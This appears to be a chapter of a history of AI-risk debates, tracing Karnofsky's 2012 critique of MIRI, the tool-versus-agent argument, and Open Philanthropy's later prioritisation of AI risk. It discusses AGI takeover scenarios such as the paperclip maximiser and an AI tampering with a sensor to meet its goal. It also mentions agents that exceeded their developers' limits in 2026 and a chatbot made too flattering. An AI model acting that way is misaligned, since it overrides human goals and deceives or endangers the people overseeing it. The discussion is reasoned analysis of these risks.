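1. In the next 20 to 100 years, someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
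2. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and will act to get the highest score it can.
3. It will be able to reshape the world, and humans will not be able to stop it.
4. If its utility function roughly matches what humans want, it is "Friendly" and will make the world better. Otherwise it will in effect wipe humanity out.
5. Humans value only a tiny fraction of the possible outcomes, so an AGI will be Unfriendly unless its designers take great care.
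6. Someone must therefore develop a theory of Friendliness in time for the first AGI.

Karnofsky had several familiar doubts about the institute's scenario. AGI might be far away, less powerful than the institute thought, or willing to bargain with humans instead of attacking them. He pointed out that humans are much smarter than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them, but mosquitoes still exist. He wrote that if these had been the only objections, he would have found the scenario likely enough to be worth investing in. He based his case against funding the institute on three other objections.

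### Whether a "Friendly" AGI would be safe

Karnofsky thought that if the institute built an AGI and switched it on, the chance of a disaster would be over 90 percent, even if it had a seemingly airtight argument that the AGI was Friendly and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument and found no fault. The designers might have made a mistake in turning their values into mathematics, or the values themselves might have terrible consequences that nobody had foreseen. The AGI might also misunderstand the world in a way that showed only after it had changed a great deal.

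Karnofsky quoted a LessWrong commenter, Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still find errors in their security proofs after decades of practice, and that the designers of an AGI would get no practice. Karnofsky's underlying worry was that complicated plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them along the way.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, replied at length that July. He agreed that Friendly AI was very hard to build, but thought that not trying would be even worse. He argued that the objection counted against the institute only if there was a safer alternative. He had a point, since a theory that lowered the risk of an otherwise certain disaster to 90 percent would be worth a great deal of money. The two men did not settle the matter, and Muehlhauser later wrote that they seemed to be talking past each other.

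In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky objected to Karnofsky's estimate, asking how he could know in advance that a hundred experts would miss something. Yudkowsky argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and that most of the work would go into choosing the right thing to prove. He said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and faced no penalty for a wrong guess. But Karnofsky was worried because he thought there would be only one guess. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his estimate.

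### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's safer alternative was the Google Maps design, which he now called a "tool". He defined an agent as a program that calculates which action would maximise some quantity P, given its data, and then performs that action. A tool makes the same calculation but summarises it for the user, with the likely consequences and some alternatives. *Tools versus agents*, a post about his critique, gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If the AI is a tool, a person can read the plans before anything happens.

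Karnofsky thought programmers could run practically all existing software as a tool. He also thought a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone because it would not want anything. People could use it to study Friendliness and to test a utility function before putting it into an agent. He distinguished it from the "oracle" in the institute's writings, which he understood as an AGI with its own goals that humans keep confined and use to answer questions.

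Holden Karnofsky complained that the institute assumed an AGI would be an agent and had published almost nothing on the idea of building one as a tool instead. He concluded that if the institute's work had any effect on the risk of extinction, it would increase that risk by encouraging people to build agents, though he thought it far more likely that the work would have no effect.

Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is an instruction in English that someone still has to turn into a program. Karnofsky's sketch had the program score every possible action, but even Google Maps doesn't check every possible route. A planner has to search selectively, and how it searches affects what it finds. Computer scientists needed decades, new algorithms and a cluster of computers to find a way of solving any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A program that could outdo those scientists would have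 to do original research and write its own code, so it would be much less like Google Maps.

Yudkowsky also doubted that users could check the plans. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a search through billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, nobody may be able to tell whether it will work. The designers might then tell the program to prefer plans that people can understand, but this creates new problems. He adapted an example from another reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells the patient he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

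The example works only if the program chooses its words for their effect on the patient. Karnofsky had meant to rule that out, and he explained how in the comments on Yudkowsky's reply. He imagined programmers with a practical approximation of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. They could have it calculate the best policy, print the policy by a fixed procedure and answer questions about its effects, without giving it any code to carry the policy out. They would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry it out by other means. Karnofsky thought this would be better than working out a theory in advance, because people could learn from experiments.

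Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can only aim for certain readings on its own sensors. It predicts those readings by combining an enormous number of programs, and nobody knows what the parts of those programs stand for. A doctor could therefore ask it for a plan that leads to a healthy reading on a scanner, but not for one that makes the patient healthy. A plan to tamper with the scanner would also satisfy the request. He said nobody had solved how to give such a system a goal in the outside world.

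Yudkowsky's main conclusion was that safe tools and safe agents require much the same expertise, so the institute would be useful in either case. He said that tool AI had not been the obvious solution to pioneers such as Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, so it was unfair to call the institute negligent for not discussing it. He added that most software doesn't need a person's permission for each action. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs buy and sell faster than anyone could approve the orders. Muehlhauser argued that the power of agents would give teams an incentive to build them, so even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might not be.

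These replies show that Karnofsky's tool was much harder to specify than he made it sound. They don't show that it would be as dangerous as an agent, and Yudkowsky told readers of the original post that he didn't completely deny a difference in safety between the two.

### Whether the theory would ever matter

Finally, Karnofsky objected that the institute's story depended on a sudden jump from computers that beat humans at some things to one that beats them at everything. He thought specialised AI would probably change the world first, and would help people study the problem so much better that any earlier theory would be useless.

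Karnofsky also argued that Friendliness might come more or less automatically. The programmers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, could judge its intelligence only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, so making it more intelligent meant making it do what they wanted. He thought there was an over 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless.

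Taken literally, Karnofsky's two estimates imply a less than 10 percent chance that the theory matters and, if it does, a less than 10 percent chance that it works, or less than 1 percent overall. But a real chance of nearly 1 percent to save humanity would be an extraordinary bargain, so these estimates alone could not justify turning the institute down. His case also depended on his argument that rough estimates deserve a heavy discount, his fear that the work would do harm, and his doubts about the people doing it.

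Muehlhauser replied that the case for the institute didn't require a sudden jump. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks and won't necessarily do what people like. Research can improve the odds of a good outcome, he said, and should start early because it may take a long time. He also said Karnofsky had misunderstood the kind of team the institute wanted. Its experts would not commit to one design, and part of their job would be to work out which research was likely to stay relevant.

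This argument is stronger because it makes fewer assumptions. However, it supports research on AI risk in general, so a donor who accepts it still needs a reason to think that this particular group would do the research well.

### The institute as an organisation

The institute was attempting something nobody had done before, so Karnofsky gave a lot of weight to the general competence of its staff, but he found little sign of it. Its two best-known supporters were Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no public statement from either endorsing its specific views, and he suspected from their talks that they disagreed with it. Muehlhauser conceded that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them.

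Karnofsky also thought the staff avoided tests they might fail. Their near-term goals were either basic, such as a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. Muehlhauser agreed that the institute should test itself where it could, but said that developing commercial products would distract it from its mission.

To Karnofsky, the institute's staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational. He had read most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, and enjoyed them, but he wrote that good essays about basketball don't prove that their author can play. He wanted to see objective achievements, and he worried that people who thought themselves more rational than their critics would stop listening to them. Muehlhauser replied that rationality only weakly predicts success, though he admitted that he and his colleagues had often overestimated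 their own rationality.

The institute seemed to spend most of its time on things other than AI or Friendliness theory. Muehlhauser said it had needed to attract supporters first, because a research team would require at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians.

Karnofsky also raised a 2009 theft of $118,803, about 22 percent of the institute's $541,080 budget that year. He saw it as a major failure of hiring or financial controls, and he had found no satisfactory public account of what had happened. Muehlhauser replied that two former employees had taken the money and that the institute had won judgments requiring them to repay all of it. He said it had recovered several thousand dollars so far and that at least three staff members now checked the accounts regularly.

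In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser was blunter about management. He listed improvements such as a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping, and said they came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. He wrote that lack of money had not been the obstacle to many of them. This supported Karnofsky's account of the past, but was also some evidence that the new leadership could do better.

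### A promising cause without a charity to match

Karnofsky still called reducing global catastrophic risks, especially those that might lead to human extinction, "a relatively high-potential cause" and said it was on the agenda of GiveWell Labs. But he didn't think donors should support the institute just because nobody else was working on the problem. He suggested putting their money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor can recommend grants later, and waiting for better options. He thought this would help the institute's mission more than a donation, because it would give the institute a reason to improve.

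Muehlhauser thought reforming the institute would be easier than starting again, since it already had donors, supporters and experience. He also pointed out that the charity holding a donor-advised fund could legally ignore the donor's wishes, though he later accepted that this was unlikely.

Karnofsky had sent a draft of the post to Muehlhauser, who said he generally thought the complaints were either correct or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted that response significantly in the institute's favour. He had a good impression of the new leaders and expected some improvement, but he thought it was too early to judge the institute by them.

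Karnofsky was less persuaded by the replies on AI itself. He continued to defend his argument about tool AI after reading Yudkowsky's response, and he attributed some of his disagreement with Muehlhauser to deep differences in outlook related to Pascal's mugging. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he was still asking Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser who was doing what at the institute. By 2016 he had dropped the distinction between tools and agents as a reason to doubt the cause.

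### What developers went on to build

For a while, Karnofsky's forecast looked better than Tallinn's. The chatbots that became popular after late 2022 could discuss almost anything, but they mostly answered questions and left the user to act. In 2025 and 2026 the leading developers sold both tools and agents, and put much effort into the agents. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser for the customer. Anthropic followed in February with Claude Code, which edits a programmer's files and runs commands.

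These agents are structured much as Tallinn described. A language model gets a goal and proposes an action, such as running a command. An ordinary program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action, until the job is finished. Tallinn was also right that developers would use AI to write software. Karnofsky had expected developers to let an AI act only when they were very confident that it was safe. They were less cautious, and in some of the incidents of 2026 agents exceeded the limits their developers had set.

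The line between tools and agents turned out to be less sharp than either side had suggested. Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, and users can switch this off for commands they trust. Karnofsky had proposed something similar in 2012, writing that people could drop particular steps of human review once they had seen that those steps worked. A system that only produces text can also cause trouble. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot too flattering. The update was a mild case of what Yudkowsky had warned about, a program that tells people what will please them.

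The technology also did not look much like what either side had imagined. Programmers do not write a utility function for a language model, which the institute's scenario required, and they cannot read off a list of actions and scores, as they could with Karnofsky's tool. Companies have improved their systems mostly by experiment and without a finished theory of Friendliness, much as Karnofsky expected. So far the systems have improved in steps, not in one jump to a machine that humans cannot stop.

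None of this tests Karnofsky's estimate that a "Friendly" AGI would end in disaster, because nobody has switched on an AGI of the kind he described. Sales figures also don't show which design is safer. He may have been right that tools are safer than agents, and wrong only in expecting developers to stick to tools. Tallinn and Muehlhauser were right that people would build agents, but a donor in 2012 needed to know whether the institute's research would make those agents safer.

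## What changed Holden Karnofsky's mind between 2012 and 2016

By September 2016 Karnofsky had gone from being a sceptic about funding work on AI risk to an advocate. He explained why in a long personal document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, and in a shorter summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He thought he should explain his views because Open Philanthropy deliberately gave its leaders a large say in which causes it funded.

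Karnofsky's change of mind was smaller than it appears. When he first heard MIRI's ideas in 2007, he already accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible, that it could transform society and that it would not necessarily share human values. In 2012 he called reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause. But he saw no reason to believe MIRI when the people who seemed best qualified to judge its ideas did not support them.

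### The missing experts

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that any important topic would have a community of experts with credentials. MIRI's staff did not seem to be those experts, and hardly anyone who did seem to be one endorsed them. He inferred that the real experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. Friends in technical fields often found his distinction between tools and agents intuitive, so he guessed that it was the main counterargument and the reason MIRI had so little support.

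Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He learned from them that most of their colleagues either had no interest in MIRI's questions or avoided them for fear of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have a specific reason to dismiss the danger.

In January 2014, his staff began a shallow investigation, their term for a brief look at a cause before deciding whether to study it further. They interviewed several senior computer scientists, including Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he gave several reasons why his colleagues paid little attention to long-term risks. The subject reminded people of science fiction, and some researchers took warnings as an attack on their field. Most had more immediate problems to work on, and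 nobody had a technical framework for studying this one. None of these reasons shows that the danger is unreal. Russell did mention one argument for waiting, which was that a panel of AI researchers had concluded a few years earlier that the technology was too far off to be a present concern. He thought that argument had become weaker as progress sped up.

That June, Karnofsky wrote that he was trying to find out whether there was little activity because of "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or because people were failing to act when it might well help. He guessed it was the latter.

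### The reception of *Superintelligence*

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* later in 2014. He argued that AI might go very quickly from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, and that a system with a badly chosen goal could then wipe out humanity. In one of his examples, an AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. The AI has no malice and is doing exactly what its designers told it to do.

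Karnofsky skimmed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before its release and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it, but it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell publicly agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky's friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He also noticed that none of the researchers who criticised the book used an argument like his about tools and agents. He concluded that the distinction probably hadn't kept experts away from the subject, and that it might not matter much.

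Stuart Russell had already brought up Bostrom's paperclip example in his conversation with GiveWell, and he was an adviser to a Cambridge centre that studied existential risk, so his agreement was not really a reaction to the book. It was still useful to learn that a prominent researcher could say such things openly without a colleague decisively rebutting them.

Some people did try to answer Bostrom, many of them in an online discussion called "The Myth of AI". In Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the write-up of the shallow investigation, Karnofsky's staff considered these replies broadly representative of the case against worrying about AI, but found them largely unconvincing. They agreed with Stuart Russell that many critics had missed the best arguments. Some had discussed conscious machines with hostile emotions, for example, when Bostrom's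 concern was a machine that faithfully pursued the wrong objective.

### Puerto Rico and the first grant

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation that works on existential risks, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Open Philanthropy, which had paused its investigation to wait for the conference, sent Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt. Many AI researchers then signed an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial".

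In an early 2015 update, Open Philanthropy took the letter as fairly clear evidence that a wide variety of experts saw real risks and thought useful preparation was possible. Karnofsky didn't read it as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, because its wording was broad. But the letter and the reports from the conference convinced him that he had been wrong to expect strong hidden counterarguments. His staff still ranked biosecurity first among global catastrophic risks, and put AI in the next group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms.

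MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) was more enthusiastic, predicting that some people would look back on the Puerto Rico conference as the birthplace of AI alignment as a field. It gave part of the credit to early summits and blogs, and thanked MIRI's long-time donors for making it possible.

After the conference Elon Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, and the institute invited proposals for about $6 million of it. Around 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million in total. The institute funded 37 projects, including one on keeping autonomous weapons under human control and several on AI systems that learn what people want by observing them. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). It wanted to fund good proposals that would otherwise be rejected, and it worried that rejection would put talented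 applicants off a new field. Its money was also more flexible than Musk's, which paid for $2 million of work in each of three years and so was hard to spend in full if the institute funded any shorter projects.

Nick Beckstead helped choose AI grants in 2015 while he was a research analyst at GiveWell.

Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) gave a mixed verdict. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Six of these had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. The whole programme had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, but staff thought Open Philanthropy's money had probably added relatively little to its wider effect on the field, because the programme would have gone ahead anyway. Lempel thought the grant was worth the money but was less sure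 it was worth the time he had spent on it. Staff had also become more concerned that some researchers would relabel their existing work as AI safety without changing it.

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed that the alignment problem posed a real risk, but he worried that the cause had become less neglected now that others had noticed it too and Musk had given it money. Over the following year he commissioned a survey of the field from Daniel Dewey, a researcher who had helped run the grants programme. He also substantially revised his estimate of when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that brings a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The survey and the new estimate both made the cause look better to him.

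### Why tools began to look harder to build

Karnofsky's idea of a safe tool depended on his guesses that people would generally be able to see how an AI reached its conclusions and that agents would not be easier to build than tools. He had always known that either guess might be wrong, and he became much less confident in both as he learned about deep learning and reinforcement learning.

In deep learning, programmers build a network with a huge number of adjustable settings, show it examples and change the settings slightly after each batch of errors, instead of writing the rules that the system follows. What the system learns is spread across all those settings, so nobody can simply read it off as a list of reasons.

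In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, gets a numerical reward when it does well, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more. A system trained this way on a video game learns to play it. Its programmers could make it display each move and wait for approval, but the training doesn't give them an explanation of why the move is good. Stuart Russell had told GiveWell that training might not avoid the problem of stating exactly what people want, because someone still has to decide what earns the reward.

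This was the most substantial technical argument in Karnofsky's account, and it weakened one of his main objections from 2012. It did much less to address his doubts that anyone could prove an AGI safe in advance, or that early theories would still be useful by the time AGI was developed. He also still saw some potential in tools. He said that what he had learned about experts mattered more than this argument.

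### His opinion of effective altruists

Karnofsky had also revised his opinion of the people who first told him about AI risk. He had enjoyed their blogs and style of argument since 2007, but he thought they had accomplished little and tended to draw enormous conclusions from short, abstract arguments. When he tried such arguments on his friends, they usually found them "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". He suspected his own interest in them was a weakness, and tried to become more like people with solid achievements.

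By 2016 he saw effective altruists as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group, partly because they had noticed AI risk early. When Open Philanthropy compared causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, most of the causes that excited effective altruists did very well, including farm animal welfare and biosecurity. He had also found that key staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford rarely relied on tiny probabilities, although they sometimes argued only that a probability was at least 1 or 10 percent. Carl Shulman particularly impressed him by reading research as critically as GiveWell's staff did. Successful people outside the community often seemed too busy to have thought carefully about these questions.

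Karnofsky considered whether he had changed his mind because he had made new friends, and decided that this was a minor factor. He shared a house with Beckstead but saw little of other effective altruists socially. The professional ties were closer, and GiveWell disclosed many of them when it described the 2015 grant. Muehlhauser, who had defended the Singularity Institute in 2012, now worked for GiveWell. Two other GiveWell analysts shared a house with Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor at MIRI, which had submitted two of the proposals. Karnofsky and his staff therefore probably heard the case for worrying about AI more often, and from people they knew better, than the case against, though none of this shows bad faith.

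Karnofsky acknowledged that his changes of mind had influenced each other. He trusted the arguments about AI more because he thought better of effective altruists, and he thought better of effective altruists partly because they had been early on AI. He therefore risked counting the same evidence twice. His findings on animals and biosecurity lessened that risk, but they were also judgements about which causes looked promising, and nobody yet knew how well work on those causes would turn out.

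### Feedback and the history of big ideas

Karnofsky used to think people rarely achieved much without a feedback loop, in which they try something, see how it goes, make small changes and try again. He had hoped GiveWell would give charities better feedback. He distrusted anyone who planned to improve the world mainly by reasoning, and work on AI risk seemed to him a particularly bad case of this.

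Studying history made Karnofsky less strict. One of GiveWell Labs' first projects was a review of 100 claimed successes in philanthropy. They impressed him more than he had expected, and many had involved little feedback. He was also struck by Bell Labs and Xerox PARC, research laboratories that made great advances with little competition or accountability. He admired Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who used simple arguments to reach conclusions that many people found repugnant. These included support for equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts, and opposition to slavery. Karnofsky now thought that a simple argument with surprising implications deserved serious attention until someone found a flaw in it. This thinking also contributed to hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy's practice of funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that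 a few will succeed greatly.

But people remember Bentham partly because he turned out to be right. A fair test would also count the simple, shocking arguments that led to nothing or did harm. Karnofsky was aware of this problem, and replied that a few very large foundations had produced too many of the successes for luck to explain, and that many scientists had been right about several different things. He also admitted that he hadn't kept good records of what he had read, so his impression is hard for anyone else to check.

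Karnofsky still thought that most effective altruists valued feedback too little, and that people without much time to think about giving could very reasonably support GiveWell's top charities. He thought these donors could do so and still rationally care about future generations.

### How good were his reasons?

Karnofsky had heard most of the argument for the danger from MIRI before 2012, and he thought Bostrom's message was largely the same. He later learned about deep learning and reinforcement learning. Most of the other evidence that changed his mind was social evidence about who had thought about the problem, who agreed that it was real and whether they seemed sensible.

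It was reasonable for Karnofsky to use social evidence, and his earlier scepticism had relied on it too. He was right to stop treating the experts' silence as disagreement once he learned that few of them had considered the question. But this only removed a reason for doubt and didn't show that AI was dangerous.

He also gave weight to the fact that he and his staff had looked for a good rebuttal and not found one. How much this should count depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed. Call that chance f, and let r be the probability, before the search, that a strong rebuttal exists. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

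probability that a rebuttal exists = r(1 − f) ÷ (r(1 − f) + 1 − r)

Suppose r, the probability that a rebuttal exists, is 50 percent. If the search had an 80 percent chance of finding an existing rebuttal, finding none lowers r to about 17 percent. If it had a 20 percent chance, finding none lowers r only to about 44 percent.

Open Philanthropy's search was serious. Its staff interviewed computer scientists, read the critics, went to the conference and invited readers to judge the critics' arguments for themselves. But Karnofsky had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. If so, f may have been quite low, because the people best placed to find a flaw had only just started thinking about the subject. The lack of a rebuttal was therefore weaker evidence than it would have been after decades of debate.

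The staff also looked for good arguments that the risks were not worth *preparing* for. This was a demanding test for critics, because a danger can be very unlikely even if nobody can prove that it is. The test makes sense for deciding whether to investigate further or spend a modest amount. A funder that wants to make a cause one of its main priorities also needs positive reasons to think that the danger is likely enough and that its money will help.

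The staff's treatment of the open letter was less convincing. They weren't sure whether the signers meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. If the signers did, the staff saw this as a reason to take the problem more seriously. If not, the staff took it as a sign that well-placed people were failing to examine the question, which gave them another reason to worry and prepare. That is a reasonable argument that the problem was neglected, but poor evidence that it was real. In 2012 Karnofsky had counted the same lack of engagement against MIRI.

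It would have been better to ask many researchers what they thought. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, began a series of large surveys in 2016.

Karnofsky said that new observations had changed his mind gradually. He didn't think he had held his old views out of stubbornness or bad logic, but he said that some people had been better informed than he was and had rationally disagreed with him. He would not necessarily call someone unreasonable for reading his account and still holding his old position, and he thought his new views might be just as flawed as his old ones.

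### Other people who investigated

Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist who writes the blog jefftk, looked into the same question a year later but did not become an advocate for prioritising AI risk. In *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), he wrote that nobody really seemed to know why people who wanted to prioritise it disagreed so sharply with mainstream machine learning researchers, and he set aside about a month to find out.

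He had trouble finding the sceptics' side in writing. Nearly everything on the reading list he posted in *Looking into AI Risk* was by people who thought the risk should be a priority, so he asked readers for pieces by machine learning experts who disagreed. He also interviewed researchers. In *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), he sorted the views he had come across into three groups:

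- Most machine learning researchers seemed to think that AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful work on its safety.
- Others, especially people who worked on AGI, thought that making current systems safer would help with future ones.
- MIRI and its supporters thought that safety required a theory of intelligence and decision-making first.

Kaufman reported in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017) that people's views on whether to start work seemed to depend more on whether they expected AGI to resemble existing systems, and whether they thought theorists could make progress without testing their ideas, than on how far away they thought AGI was. He had wrongly guessed that timing was the main source of disagreement. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told him that the AI risk community was drawing conclusions that were consistent with each other but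 that nobody had checked against the world. Littman argued that such work probably isn't progress if nobody can tell whether it is.

By 2017 some experts had reasons for their lack of interest. These were mostly reasons to doubt the research rather than the danger of a powerful AI with the wrong goal, so someone could accept both Bostrom's warning and Littman's objection.

Kaufman finished the *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017) unsure whether AI risk should be a high priority. He found highly qualified researchers confidently asserting things that others considered absurd, and he thought he would need to know much more about machine learning to judge between them. He still wanted some people to work on AI safety and favoured slow, steady growth of the field. His advice was therefore fairly close to what Open Philanthropy had done in 2015, but he wouldn't have made the larger commitment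 that followed.

Dario Amodei moved closer to Karnofsky's new position. In 2011 he had doubted that anyone understood the danger well enough to prevent it. By 2015, as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, he thought research on existing machine learning methods could plausibly reduce the risk, for instance by making a system's decisions easier to understand or helping it recognise when it might be wrong. He told Kaufman in 2017 that companies would tend to spend too little on such work because much of the benefit would come later. He seems to have changed his mind in large part because researchers now had specific problems to work on.

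Others became more or less worried after seeing what developers had built. In his post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Soares, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist close to the rationalists, credited both their writing and "empirical reality" with changing his mind. He wished that he had come round sooner. A rationalist who read *Superintelligence* after the rise of large language models wrote in *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* that the book had made them less worried, because Bostrom's case seemed to depend on a very specific picture of how advanced AI would work, and language models had provided little evidence for it and some against it.

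## Open Philanthropy's case for AI risk as a priority

In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority for the year. He committed senior staff time more than money, because he wasn't sure they would find many large grants to make, and he promised to review the decision in about a year. He didn't have the studies GiveWell would have wanted, showing that this kind of work succeeds, so he argued from the three criteria for choosing causes and from the view that philanthropists should accept a great deal of failure.

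### How the three criteria work

Open Philanthropy's *Cause Selection* describes how staff look for causes that are important, neglected and tractable. They use these criteria informally, without a formula. In a shallow investigation, they talk to a few experts and do some background reading. If the cause still looks promising, they study it in more depth and sometimes make small grants to learn what there is to fund.

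80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, did turn them into a formula, which shows how they can stand in for a cost-effectiveness estimate:

importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved

tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When the three are multiplied together the percentages cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar. Suppose that getting rid of a disease would give people a million more years of healthy life, so that each percentage point is worth 10,000 years. Funders already spend $10 million on it, and another 1 percent, or $100,000, would solve a further 0.2 percent of the problem. Then

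10,000 × 0.2 × (1 ÷ 100,000) = 0.02 healthy years per dollar

or $50 for each healthy year. If funders were already spending $100 million and the other two factors stayed the same, a 1 percent increase would cost $1 million and each healthy year would cost $500.

The formula favours neglected problems because it is usually combined with an assumption of diminishing returns. Let V be the value of solving the whole problem and p(R) the fraction of it solved by total spending of R. An extra dollar is worth V × p′(R), where p′ is the slope of p. Tractability is R × p′(R) and neglectedness is 1/R, so R cancels when they are multiplied. If p rises with the logarithm of R, each doubling of spending solves the same additional share of the problem. Tractability is then constant, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what funders already spend.

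The formula fails for a problem that gets no money at all, because any donation is an infinite percentage increase. If someone defined a cause as helping one poor person whom no charity helps, it would count as infinitely neglected, even though helping her costs the same as helping her neighbour. Estimating the slope directly avoids this, but anyone who can do that already has most of the answer and hardly needs the three criteria.

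The three factors are more useful when nobody can estimate directly how much good extra money would do. Few people could say what another $1,000 would do for AI safety, but they may find it easier to guess how much solving the problem would be worth, how much funders spend on it, and how much doubling that spending would help. The guesses can still be badly wrong. If each is off by a factor of ten and the errors all push the answer in the same direction, the answer will be off by a factor of a thousand. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection*, 80,000 Hours itself urges caution in interpreting the results.

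### Hits-based giving

A month before the AI announcement, Karnofsky explained in *Hits-based giving* (2016) that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund projects that were more than 90 percent likely to fail. He judged grants by expected value, so in principle he had no preference between a safe grant and a long shot. In practice he expected long shots to do better, because a few had succeeded on a scale that could make up for many failures. For example, the Rockefeller Foundation paid for the farming research that led to the Green Revolution. By one biographer's account, Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill.

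A funder who insisted on strong evidence would probably have turned both projects down. Open Philanthropy dropped GiveWell's requirement for such evidence because producing it usually takes sustained, expensive work. By the time an idea has strong evidence behind it, other funders have normally explored it, so it is no longer neglected. Work on policy or basic science is also hard to test in a way that predicts whether it will succeed.

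Karnofsky relied instead on the judgment of his staff. His ideal grant was one that a trusted staff member with deep knowledge of the field was excited about and could defend under questioning, even if it sounded strange to Karnofsky at first. Staff would learn what experts thought without deferring to them, but he considered it a bad sign if no expert agreed. He also warned that Open Philanthropy's write-ups, unlike GiveWell's, would not always give readers enough reason to trust its conclusions. In a talk that Open Philanthropy (2017) published, he said this approach was in some ways the opposite of GiveWell's.

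In another talk, at an Open Philanthropy (2017) event in New York, he compared it to venture capital, where one enormous success can pay for nine failures. The comparison fits AI risk poorly because investors can see which companies made them money, while a funder who tries to prevent a catastrophe may never learn whether a grant helped.

The odds of success are hard to check, even when success is easy to see. If a funder makes 20 grants that each have a 10 percent chance of success, all 20 will fail 12 percent of the time. If the true chance is only 1 percent, all 20 will fail 82 percent of the time. Twenty failures would suggest that the funder was choosing badly, but wouldn't prove it. *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, a post on an effective altruism forum, proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

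### Transformative AI within 20 years

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI in more detail. A system would count if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It would also count if it could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or wages in 2016, at a similar cost. AI surveillance or weapons would count if they were themselves the main cause of a change as large as the industrial revolution. A system that was brilliant only at research could qualify, because it would not have to match people at everything.

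He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more, "with moderate robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident the most thorough possible investigation would produce a figure of at least 10 percent. He was highly confident it would produce at least 1 percent. About half of those 20 years have now passed.

Surveys gave Karnofsky some support, but he didn't trust them much. In the one he found most useful, by Müller and Bostrom, researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10 percent chance that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He suspected that most had answered without much thought. Some might have taken part because they were unusually enthusiastic about AI, and others might have overlooked how quickly the field was growing.

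Karnofsky gave more weight to long discussions with Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah, three fairly junior researchers who were also his close friends. Together with three other researchers, they listed the "core open problems" in AI, kinds of reasoning that people could do but machines could not yet do. It was not clear that the list was long. Many of the problems seemed like they might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error.

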